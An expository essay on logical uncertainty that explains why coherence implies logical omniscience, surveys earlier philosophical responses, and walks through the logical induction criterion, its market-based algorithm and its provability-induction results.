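# Logical uncertainty for bounded reasoners: logical induction and optimal polynomial-time estimators

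## Uncertainty about facts that logic already settles

Logical uncertainty is doubt about a claim whose truth or falsity already follows from what the doubter accepts, and it comes from a lack of time to compute. For example, the definition of π fixes its 10^100th digit, but no one has computed it, and most people who had to bet on it would give each of the ten possible digits about a one in ten chance. Mathematicians are also uncertain in this way about more important claims, such as the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly two. Yitang Zhang proved in a 2014 paper that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall that this result tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture, though they could not say by how much. Standard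 probability theory is the usual guide to such adjustments, but it does not allow for doubt about mathematics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives one exact standard for uncertain opinions about facts that logic already settles. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy should be able to make unlimited profits from those opinions. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) gives another standard, under which a guess is good if no other efficient program guesses appreciably better.

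Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but is unsure what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, the uncertainty is empirical. Thinking cannot remove it, so someone has to look at the coin, and the observer can then use Bayes' theorem to update their beliefs. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and the observer has not done the calculation, the uncertainty is logical. No observation is needed in this case, and thinking for longer can and should change the observer's belief. Real problems usually involve both kinds of uncertainty.

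Logicians make "already follows" exact by fixing a formal theory: a language with a strict grammar, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and a theorem is any sentence that ends a proof. Because a machine can check proofs line by line, a machine with unlimited time could also print every theorem, one after another. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication, and allow proof by induction. Small as it is, its sentences can describe the running of any computer program, and whenever a program halts with some output, Peano arithmetic proves that it does. So it either proves or refutes "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". The proof may just be very long. (If Peano arithmetic is consistent,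 there are also sentences that it neither proves nor refutes. Doubt about those is a different matter, since no amount of computing inside the theory would end it.)

### Why coherence forces omniscience

A set of probabilities is coherent when it agrees with the laws of probability and with all the logical relations between the sentences. Haim Gaifman first formalized this idea in 1964. The mathematics blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives three axioms for coherence: a trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and the probability of A equals that of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B". Together, these axioms rule out the one-in-ten bet on π.

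Garrabrant and colleagues give the argument in a few lines. The full version follows, with φ standing for the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7.

1. If the digit is a 7, then φ follows from the definition of π, and no logically possible case makes φ false.
2. A implies B when no possible case makes A true and B false. As φ is never false, every sentence implies it, and "1+1=2" is one of them.
3. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). By the third axiom, Pr(B) = Pr(B and A) + Pr(B and not A). Since A implies B, "B and A" is equivalent to A, so Pr(B) is Pr(A) plus something that cannot be negative.
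4. The reasoner is certain that 1+1=2.

Hence Pr(φ) = 1. If the digit is not 7, the same steps applied to "not φ" give Pr(φ) = 0, so 1/10 is wrong in either case. The argument is not specific to π, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of every logical consequence of what it accepts. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

Step 2 holds even if "1+1=2" seems to have no bearing on late digits of π, because the step uses "implies" in the ordinary logical sense. A longer argument that actually calculated the digit would reach the same conclusion. The axiom about equivalent sentences, which step 3 uses, is more open to objection. It applies whether or not the reasoner has noticed the equivalence, so a person can violate it without being confused, simply by not having finished a calculation. The only way to obey it is to get the digit right, and the argument doesn't help the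 reasoner do that.

### The bookie who has done the calculation

The best-known defence of coherence uses bets and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a probability as a price. Someone who gives a claim 60% will buy or sell, for 60 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the person's own prices, that together lose that person money however things turn out. If I price "rain tomorrow" and "no rain tomorrow" at 60 cents each, a bookie can sell me both shares for $1.20 and will owe me one dollar whether or not it rains. According to the argument, a Dutch book is possible exactly when prices are incoherent.

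Suppose the reasoner prices φ at 10 cents and the digit is in fact a 7. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys a share for 10 cents and collects a dollar, at no risk, because φ cannot be false. If the digit were a 4, the bookie would instead sell shares at 10 cents and never pay out. A bookie can exploit any price strictly between zero and a dollar in the same way, and correcting the price of φ does not protect the reasoner on the next theorem. To be safe, the reasoner has to price every theorem at a dollar from the start.

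The two cases are alike under the definition of a Dutch book, but they seem very different as criticisms. With the weather, I could have found my mistake by comparing two of my own prices, and the bookie needed no knowledge that I lacked. With π, the bookie profits only by doing a calculation that the reasoner did not do, and it is hard to see what is irrational about losing to someone with a faster computer. Yuan judges the requirement much too strong for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but restrict which bookies count.

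### Weaker axioms

The statistician I. J. Good raised this complaint long before either framework existed. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he found it natural, at least for betting, to give a probability of about 1/10 to the millionth digit of π being a 7, but conceded that his own theory forced him to reject that judgment. He proposed changing one axiom so that equivalent propositions need equal probabilities only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. Under the new axiom, a person's set of beliefs becomes unreasonable when a contradiction is found, whereas under the old one it would have been unreasonable all along. Good thought the change also had practical value, because applied mathematicians and chess players constantly rely on claims they consider very likely but have not proved. Applied mathematicians, for example, take a late term of a convergent sequence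 to be near the limit merely because the last three terms are close together.

Savage (1967) complained in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Hacking (1967) opens *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* with this complaint. His proposal is similar to Good's in that a logical truth needs probability 1 only once the person knows it is a logical truth.

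*Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells 1990) approaches the problem from the philosophy of science. On the Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory T when Pr(T given E) is greater than Pr(T). Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein wrote down his equations of gravitation, so the drift already had probability 1, and conditioning on it could not change the probability of his theory. Yet physicists rightly counted the drift in Einstein's favour. Eells accepts the outline of Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey's answer, which is that discovering a logical relation between the equations and the drift raised confidence in the theory. A logically omniscient scientist could never make such a discovery, so the answer needs weaker probability axioms, which Eells considered desirable anyway.

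The philosopher David Corfield gives a numerical example in a comment under Yuan's post. Suppose you have derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, it gives the formula for the area of a flat ring, which you have known for years. A correct formula must pass this test, and suppose you think there is a 10% chance that yours is wrong and passes anyway. Your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, even though you already had both formulas and learned only how they are related.

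It proved difficult to write axioms that permit this uncertainty and still usefully constrain a reasoner's probabilities. Garber added sentences of the form "A implies B" to the language as unanalysed units. A reasoner could give them any probability, subject mainly to the rule that anyone certain of A and of "A implies B" must also be certain of B. Garber noted, and Eells repeats, that this rule is so weak that it would still hold if "implies" meant "and". Good's axiom has a related weakness in that, before any calculation, it permits a probability of 9/10 as well as 1/10 for the millionth digit being a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach, arguing that relaxing the laws of probability until someone finds a proof leaves open what to believe before then. They credit Savage with an early form of the missing requirement, that without better knowledge, a claim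 should get a probability matching the rate at which similar claims are true.

### A licence plate

Kosoy and Appel give the example of a car passing with the number 7614829 on its plate. A friend, who is plainly guessing, bets that the number is composite and offers you ten to one. Taking the other side is worthwhile if the chance that the number is prime exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%.

By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For this number the chance is 1/15.85, or about 6.3%, which is too low to take the bet. But the number is odd, is not divisible by 3 (its digits add up to 37), and does not end in 0 or 5. Only 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of all whole numbers pass these tests, while every large prime does, so primes are 15/4 times as common among the numbers that pass. This raises the chance to about 24%, which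 is high enough to take the bet. (Kosoy and Appel give 22%, apparently because they round 6.3% to 6% before multiplying.)

The same reasoning extends to more divisions. By a theorem of Franz Mertens, ruling out every prime factor up to x makes a number about 1.78 × ln x times as likely to be prime. None of the 57 primes below 271 divides 7614829, so the factor is nearly 10 and the probability is roughly 63%. (This figure is approximate. At 2,759, the last whole number below the square root, the formula gives 89%, but it should give 100%, because a number that survives every division up to there must be prime.) The 58th division shows that 7614829 = 271 × 28099, so the probability drops to zero and you lose the bet. Your belief moved from 6% to 24% to 63% to zero without any new observation of the car.

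Deciding whether 63% was a mistake requires a way to score guesses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. If claims of some kind are true a fraction p of the time, and a forecaster gives each of them probability q, the average score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest at q = p, so the score rewards honesty. The last column below shows the score when the same estimates are applied to all numbers of about this size, with probability zero for those that fail a division.

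| Work done | Probability that 7614829 is prime | Squared error on this number | Average squared error on numbers of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.004 | 0.059 |
| Division by 2, 3 and 5 | 24% | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| Division by every prime below 271 | 63% | 0.397 | 0.023 |
| Division by 271 as well | 0% | 0 | 0.023 |

The extra work made the guess about this number steadily worse until the last step, although it improved the guesses over numbers of the same size. We can't tell from this number alone whether 63% was a good guess, because the number is either prime or not, and the best possible guess about it was always zero. We can, however, judge a method of guessing by how well it does over a whole population of numbers.

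Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has tools for this. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the size of its input, up to a constant factor. Theorists use this as a rough line between feasible and infeasible computation. Dividing by every prime up to the square root is infeasible by this standard, since every two extra digits make the range of possible divisors ten times as long. Faster methods exist, including a polynomial-time primality test known since 2002, so a computer could easily test the licence plate number that is too hard for mental arithmetic. Worst-case difficulty concerns the hardest inputs of a given size, while average-case difficulty concerns inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on many inputs. For example, half of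 all whole numbers are even, and deciding whether an even number is prime is trivial. Average-case theory ordinarily requires exact answers on most inputs. Kosoy and Appel use its distributions over inputs but require accurate probabilities instead.

The first of two separate questions is which beliefs fit together. Suppose a program returns a single number for each input, and consider the claims that it returns 0 on input 7 and that it returns 1 on input 7. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could assign both claims a probability of 100% until it can run the program, and then correct itself. We can tell that this is bad reasoning without knowing the output, because the claims can't both be true. The question of which beliefs fit together applies to every sentence of a formal language at once, including those that no calculation will ever decide.

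Finding the best guess for the computing available requires a way to score guesses. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel are wary of assigning probabilities to sentences in general. A bet on whether 7614829 is prime can be settled in a known time by testing the number directly. A bet that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors has no such deadline, because an exception might turn up after any length of search, and if there are no exceptions, no search will ever show it. Kosoy and Appel therefore study classes of problems in which each instance has a definite answer, even if finding it is too slow to be practical. Their theory doesn't cover the conjecture about odd perfect numbers as a single question. Garrabrant and colleagues can assign a probability to that conjecture, but their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long, so their theory gives little help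 to someone who has only a few seconds to judge whether 7614829 is prime.

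## The logical induction criterion and an algorithm that meets it

Logical induction still treats probabilities as prices, but it judges a reasoner's prices over an infinite sequence of days. A reasoner can underprice a single theorem and still pass. It fails only if some efficient betting strategy could win money from it without limit while risking no more than a fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues formalize this test and give an algorithm whose prices pass it.

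### Markets, deductive processes and worlds

A pricing is a computable rule that gives every sentence of a formal language a rational number from 0 to 1. As in the Dutch book argument, the number is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, …, one for each day, so Pₙ(φ) is the price of φ on day n. The days are stages of a computation, and the reasoner may do more work each day than the day before.

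Garrabrant and colleagues picture a market as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Each day the reasoner fills in that day's column with probabilities, which record what it believes now rather than what it could work out. For example, most people know at a glance that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum to tell whether it is even.

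A deductive process is a computable procedure that adds proved sentences to a finite list over time and never removes any. Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the process as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence in Dₙ true and handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. A plausible world can still label it true that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3 and also true that it is a 7, until the deductive process releases theorems that exclude the combination. The test is shallow because a reasoner must be able to apply it. A truth table is enough to check a finite set of sentences, but no algorithm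 can check a world against everything that Peano arithmetic proves.

### Traders and exploitation

A trading strategy for day n is a set of orders for finitely many sentences. The size of each order is a function of the market's prices through day n, and a negative order is a sale. Each function is built from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by anything that is at least 1. These operations are continuous, so a very small change in a price can change an order only slightly.

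A strategy also keeps track of cash. Buying 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents, which gives the record −0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ. In general a strategy has the form

T = ξ₁ × (φ₁ − price of φ₁) + … + ξₖ × (φₖ − price of φₖ),

where each ξ is the size of an order and each bracket means "buy one share at today's price". For example, a strategy might compare φ with "not not φ", and buy as many shares of the cheaper one as the difference between the prices, while selling the same number of the dearer one. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, it buys a tenth of a share for 5 cents and sells a tenth for 6. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world and the cent is pure profit, even though the strategy contains no information about whether φ is true.

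A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program, given n, can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program writes the strategy before it has the day's prices, and the strategy's trades then depend on those prices.

After n days a trader has some cash (or debt) and a pile of shares. A world W puts a value on the whole by counting a dollar for each share in a sentence that W makes true. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

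{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process first releases the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and the sentence is still false in some plausible worlds, so the lowest plausible net value of its holdings is −$4.50. From day 10 the sentence is true in every plausible world. The trader's ten shares cost $5 and are now worth $10, and each later purchase adds a 50-cent profit, so the trader is $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because the plausible net values of its holdings over time are bounded below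 but not above.

If the same trader buys a sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes, worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible for ever. After n days, the holdings are worth n/2 dollars in the former and −n/2 dollars in the latter. The possible losses have no limit, so this trader does not exploit the market.

In a second example from Garrabrant and colleagues, Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has released "φ or ψ", every plausible world makes at least one of the two true. The shares are worth $10 if only one is true and $20 if both are, so the trader is ahead by $5 or $15. Repeating the purchase at these prices exploits the market, although the deductive process never releases φ or ψ and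 no share ever pays out. The simplest such pair is an undecidable sentence and its negation, and this is why their prices have to add up to about a dollar.

A trader can have the 87,653rd digit of π written into its program and still be efficient, so it can bet like the bookie who has calculated that digit. A logical inductor therefore cannot leave the right answer at 10 cents forever. But it may take arbitrarily long to correct the price, losing money to this trader in the meantime, provided the total loss stays finite. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that limiting traders to polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, gives cruder inductors that run faster.

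### Why orders must be continuous

Without the continuity rule, no market could meet the criterion, because some sentences are about the market's own prices. Gödel's diagonal lemma, a method for building arithmetical sentences that refer to themselves, yields for each day a sentence χ that is equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". The market is computable, so Peano arithmetic eventually proves or refutes each of these sentences.

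Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. If the market sets the price at 49 cents, χ is true, and the market has sold a share worth a dollar for 49 cents. If the market sets it at 50 cents, χ is false, and the market has paid 50 cents for a worthless share. The trader gains at least 50 cents at every possible price. There is a new χ each day, so if the trader waits for each bet to settle before making the next, it never has more than a dollar at risk, and its gains grow without limit. If traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling like this, every market would be exploitable and there would be no logical inductors.

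Because its trades must vary continuously with the price, the trader has to switch from buying to selling gradually. In a comment under Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham describes such a trader as interpolating between its two positions over a small interval of prices. Suppose it buys one share at any price up to 49 cents, sells one share at any price from 51 cents, and in between buys (50 − p) shares when the price is p cents, with a negative number meaning a sale. It does not trade at 50 cents, so that price clears the market.

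χ is false at a price of 50 cents, so selling it at that price would be profitable, but selling also lowers the price. Suppose a second trader always sells half a share. The market then clears when (50 − p) − ½ = 0, at 49.5 cents. Since this price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and the second trader loses about 25 cents to the first. The market breaks even because it only passes half a share from one to the other. A trader that always bought would raise the price above 50 cents, which would make χ false, so it would lose money too.

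Fix any rational number p strictly between 0 and 1, and for each day n take a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor, the day-n price of the day-n sentence converges to p. With p at 80%, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it falls on, and the fraction of these sentences that are true keeps returning close to 80%. The researchers compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how likely you are to give this very claim less than 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Growing confident that the claim will be true makes it false, and growing confident that it will be false makes it true, so your belief is driven towards 80%.

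"Logical Induction" interprets the continuity rule as a limit on precision, since a trader sees the prices but cannot react sharply to tiny differences in them. The paper also conjectures that bounded reasoners in general could avoid the classic paradoxes of self-reference through the same limit.

### Prices at which one trader gains almost nothing

The algorithm has three parts, which Garrabrant and colleagues call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm. MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which that strategy earns almost nothing.

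Suppose the strategy involves k sentences. A list of prices for them is a point in a k-dimensional cube with sides running from 0 to 1. Define a rule that moves each point to another point of the cube:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ the trader would buy at the old prices,

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the paper admits, but it works. The trader's orders are continuous, so the rule is continuous too. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous rule from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. (With one sentence this is easy to see, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal.)

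If the trader buys a sentence φ at the fixed point, its price must be a dollar, since the rule would otherwise have raised it, and a share of φ is worth at most a dollar. If the trader sells φ, the price must be zero, since the rule would otherwise have lowered it, so the trader receives nothing for the shares. If it does neither, φ adds no profit. Summed over the sentences, the day's trade therefore makes no profit in any world. Cunningham's comment describes this as the bookie not wanting to bet at all, which is nearly right, except that a trader that buys φ at every price pushes it to a dollar and then keeps buying for no gain.

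Brouwer's theorem proves that this point exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and its coordinates may be irrational. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds one at which the strategy for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. Such a list exists near the fixed point because the trader's gain also varies continuously with prices. Each trial takes finitely many steps, since k sentences allow only 2ᵏ combinations of true and false. By the end of any day, the trader has gained less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar in total, so it never exploits the market.

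### From one trader to all of them

There are infinitely many efficient traders, and a price that stops one from profiting may let another profit. The algorithm therefore merges them into one trader and gives that trader to MarketMaker. Adding their orders together isn't enough, because if one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses two, their sum loses a dollar a day, and protecting the market against the sum doesn't stop the first trader from profiting.

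Budgeter deals with this by capping losses. It takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and produces a copy that places the same orders but shrinks any that could push total losses past b in some plausible world. For example, if a trader with a budget of $5 is already down $4 in some plausible world, and its next order would lose $3 more there, the copy places a third of the order. Once the original has lost b dollars or more in some plausible world, the copy stops trading for good. The copy can never lose more than b dollars, and it trades exactly like the original if the original's losses always stay below b. An exploiting trader's losses are bounded by definition, so a large enough budget leaves its orders unchanged.

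TradingFirm then combines the copies. It needs a list that contains every efficient trader, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. So the list consists of pairs of a program and a polynomial. TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and if no valid strategy has come out by then, that entry does not trade. Every efficient trader turns up in the list at least once. On day n the firm uses the first n entries and places the orders

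Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars).

The sum covers infinitely many budgets, but budgets above a certain size make no difference, so the firm can combine the remaining copies.

A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so the firm loses at most 2 dollars, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If some efficient trader exploits the market, one of its copies does too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains, and the other copies can cost it at most 2 dollars, so the firm also exploits the market.

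The daily routine then goes as follows.

1. TradingFirm uses the prices of earlier days to write its combined strategy for day n.
2. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.
3. Those prices become Pₙ, and the routine starts again on day n + 1.

MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below a dollar, so the firm does not exploit this market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too, so no efficient trader does. The prices therefore form a logical inductor. This argument works for every deductive process.

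### A market cleared by hand

Suppose there are only two sentences, φ and "not φ", with prices a and b, and only the three traders in the table. As long as no budget limits the trades, the weights of all the copies of trader k add up to 2⁻ᵏ.

| Trader | Order | Weight | Weighted trade at a = 0.60, b = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys 1 − a − b shares of each sentence | 1/2 | None |
| 2 | Buys 0.7 − a shares of φ | 1/4 | Buys 0.025 shares of φ |
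| 3 | Buys 0.4 − a shares of φ | 1/8 | Sells 0.025 shares of φ |

Only trader 1 deals in "not φ", so that sentence clears when a + b = 1. Trader 1 then has nothing to do, and φ clears when

¼ × (0.7 − a) + ⅛ × (0.4 − a) = 0,

which gives a = 0.60 and b = 0.40. The price of φ is an average of 70 cents and 40 cents, with trader 2 counting twice as much as trader 3. The adjustment rule from Brouwer's argument also leads there in this case. Starting from 20 cents for both sentences, it moves them to 65 and 50 cents, then to about 56 and 43, and further rounds approach 60 and 40. In general such rounds may circle for ever, and that is why MarketMaker searches instead.

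Now suppose the deductive process has already released φ as a theorem. The price on the first day is still 60 cents, because MarketMaker doesn't use the deductive process. Budgeter does, and it counts only worlds in which φ is true. Before weighting, trader 3 sells a fifth of a share of φ each day and loses 8 cents on it, so after twelve days it has lost 96 cents. On day 13 its one-dollar copy can afford only part of its order, and from day 14 it places none. That copy had half of trader 3's weight, so φ rises to 64 cents. About twelve days later the two-dollar copy runs out too, and φ rises to about 67 cents. Trader 1 doesn't bet on whether φ is true, but its trades push "not φ" down to 36 and then 33 cents.

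With only these three traders, the price would stall at 70 cents. The full list also contains traders that buy φ at any price under a dollar once it has been proved. They push the price past 70 cents. Trader 2 then starts selling, loses money and uses up its budgets, and the price keeps rising towards a dollar. So a proof affects prices only by using up the budgets of traders who bet against the theorem. This is an indirect way to learn a theorem, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that the mechanism by which beliefs change "is not very transparent".

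### Running time and waiting time

The construction's guarantee is weak over any practical period. The firm gains less than a dollar in total and the other copies of traders in it lose at most two, so the copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader on the list with a budget of $10, that is about $3.2 billion. If it earns 10 cents a day from a mistake in the prices, the bound allows the mistake to last about 32 billion days. The market may correct itself much sooner, and weights that shrink more slowly would give a better bound. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their definitions to make the results clear, with no attempt at efficiency.

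The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, although each trader does. TradingFirm runs more traders each day, and their time limits are polynomials of ever higher degree, so no single polynomial bounds them all. Budgeter goes through combinations of truth values, whose number can double with every extra sentence, and MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions by brute force. The running time has no definite value until someone fixes the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

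No logical inductor for Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time, as the sentence χ shows. Suppose the market's prices were efficiently computable. A trader could then run the market's own program to find today's price of χ, and order one share to be bought or sold, whichever is right. A fixed order does not depend on prices, so it satisfies the continuity rule. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on every bet, and by betting on one χ at a time it would exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore needs more computing time than the traders it has to withstand.

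Running time measures how long it takes to compute each day's prices. The number of days before a given theorem's price is nearly right is a separate quantity, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it has no computable bound. For any logical inductor over a theory able to describe computations, there is no computable function f such that, for every theorem φ and every ε > 0, the price of φ stays above 1 − ε on every day after day f(φ, ε).

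The proof supposes that f is computable and uses it to decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is a theorem. Two searches run side by side:

- One search goes through all proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
- The other goes through all whole numbers b and n, looking for a case where n is greater than f(φ, 1/b) and yet Pₙ(φ) is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds, and f guarantees that the second does not. If φ is not a theorem, the first search finds no proof, but the second eventually succeeds because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1 (another result of the paper). A computable f would therefore give us an algorithm that separates theorems from non-theorems. No such algorithm exists for theories of this strength, so f is not computable.

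Prices may improve quickly on some theorems, but there is no general way to work out how long to wait for a good price, so a price of 97 cents on day 1,000 does not guarantee that it has settled. Spending more time on each day's prices might reduce the number of days needed, but Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how the two trade off.

### Solomonoff's predictor as the yardstick

Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is impractical. They say critics should compare it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, not with working methods such as belief propagation, an efficient way to approximate probabilities in a network of related variables. Solomonoff's ideal predictor receives a string of bits and predicts the next one. It considers every computable hypothesis about the source of the bits, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and updates by Bayes' theorem.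 No computer can run it, but its basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will provide a similar approach to reasoning about logical facts.

TradingFirm resembles this recipe, with its long list of programs and its shrinking weights. The main difference is that Solomonoff's experts each predict the data, while a trader only has to find an error in the combined prices, as trader 1 did in the toy market by using the rule that two prices add up to a dollar. A program that captures one small logical relation can therefore improve the whole set of prices without predicting anything. The algorithm also does not need to understand the sentences. If someone replaced each basic sentence with a number, the deductive process would release items such as "#92305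 or #19666 is true", and the prices would still come to reflect arithmetic. If the basic items were bits from a webcam, the market would learn to predict the picture.

A theorem also connects logical induction to Solomonoff's theory. If the language is extended with new symbols that stand for bits and that the axioms don't constrain, the limiting prices give a probability to every finite string of bits. Solomonoff's theory does the same through the universal semimeasure M. A string's value under M is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen program prints output beginning with that string, where short programs are much more likely to be chosen than long ones. Garrabrant and colleagues state that for some positive constant C, the limiting price of every string is at least C times its value under M. No positive constant guarantees that M is at least that constant times the limiting price.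 For example, the limiting prices give positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete and consistent answers to all questions of arithmetic, and M does not.

That result supports the comparison, though it concerns prices after infinitely many days, which no computer can reach either. At any finite time, Solomonoff's predictor does as well as any computable predictor up to a constant amount of error. A logical inductor can be run, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, but no computable function gives the day by which its price for a theorem will be close to a dollar.

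## What a logical inductor learns ahead of proof

A reasoner can get every theorem right in the long run without anticipating any of them, by pricing each sentence at zero and raising the price to a dollar when a proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this strategy to show that long-run accuracy is a weak requirement, and then prove that logical inductors do better. In each proof, they suppose that the prices keep missing some regularity, build an efficient trader that makes unlimited profit from the mistake, and conclude that no logical inductor has such prices.

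### Theorems that are easy to list and hard to prove

Take a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … and a program that writes out the nth one in time polynomial in n. The theorem called provability induction states that in every logical inductor

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

If the program lists disprovable sentences instead, the prices go to 0. The proofs can be arbitrarily long, because only the time needed to write down the sentences matters. The limit is taken over the price of the nth sentence on day n. For provable sentences, this means that for every ε > 0 there is a day N after which the price of each day's sentence is within ε of a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner", and they give no bound on N.

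"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove this in general. On input n, one such program checks every Peano arithmetic proof of up to n characters, outputs 3 if any of them proves a contradiction, and otherwise outputs the remainder when n is divided by 3. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program never outputs 3. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

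Each single case, "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2", is still a theorem, because running prg on n proves it. Writing down the case for n = 1,000,000 takes a moment, even if the run would take centuries. So the price of the nth case on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, although the deductive process may not output that case until a much later day f(n).

Suppose instead that the prices dropped below 95 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share, hold it until the deductive process has made the sentence true in every plausible world, and then repeat. Each round earns at least 5 cents, and the trader never has more than a dollar at risk, so it exploits the market.

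This sketch needs two changes before it describes a legal trader. The trader's order must shrink gradually as the price nears the threshold, to satisfy the continuity rule. The trader must also check whether a bet has settled, which may take too long for an efficient program. The trader in the full proof therefore runs the check for only n steps on day n and treats the bet as open until some check finishes. It eventually detects every settled bet, though possibly very late.

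The trader needs only the program that lists the sentences and the fact that the earlier ones keep turning out true. It doesn't need any analysis of prg. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy receiving formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had any idea how to prove it.

Pairing sentence n with day n is partly a matter of convenience. The even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences each form an efficient list too, so the market learns to price two new sentences correctly per day. It also learns to price sentence n² correctly on day n, and the same holds for any other polynomial in n. A companion theorem shows that, for large n, the price of φₙ stays close to a dollar on every day from n onwards.

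Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) apply these results to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever halts. If an efficiently computable list contains only programs that halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" approaches a dollar as n grows. If the list contains only programs that run forever, Peano arithmetic may be unable to prove that they do, and this price need not go to zero. But for every computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" does go to zero.

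### Digits that look random

Many sequences mix true and false sentences with no pattern that an efficient program can find. The best probability to assign each sentence is then the frequency of true sentences in the sequence, and the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies guarantees that a logical inductor learns to assign it.

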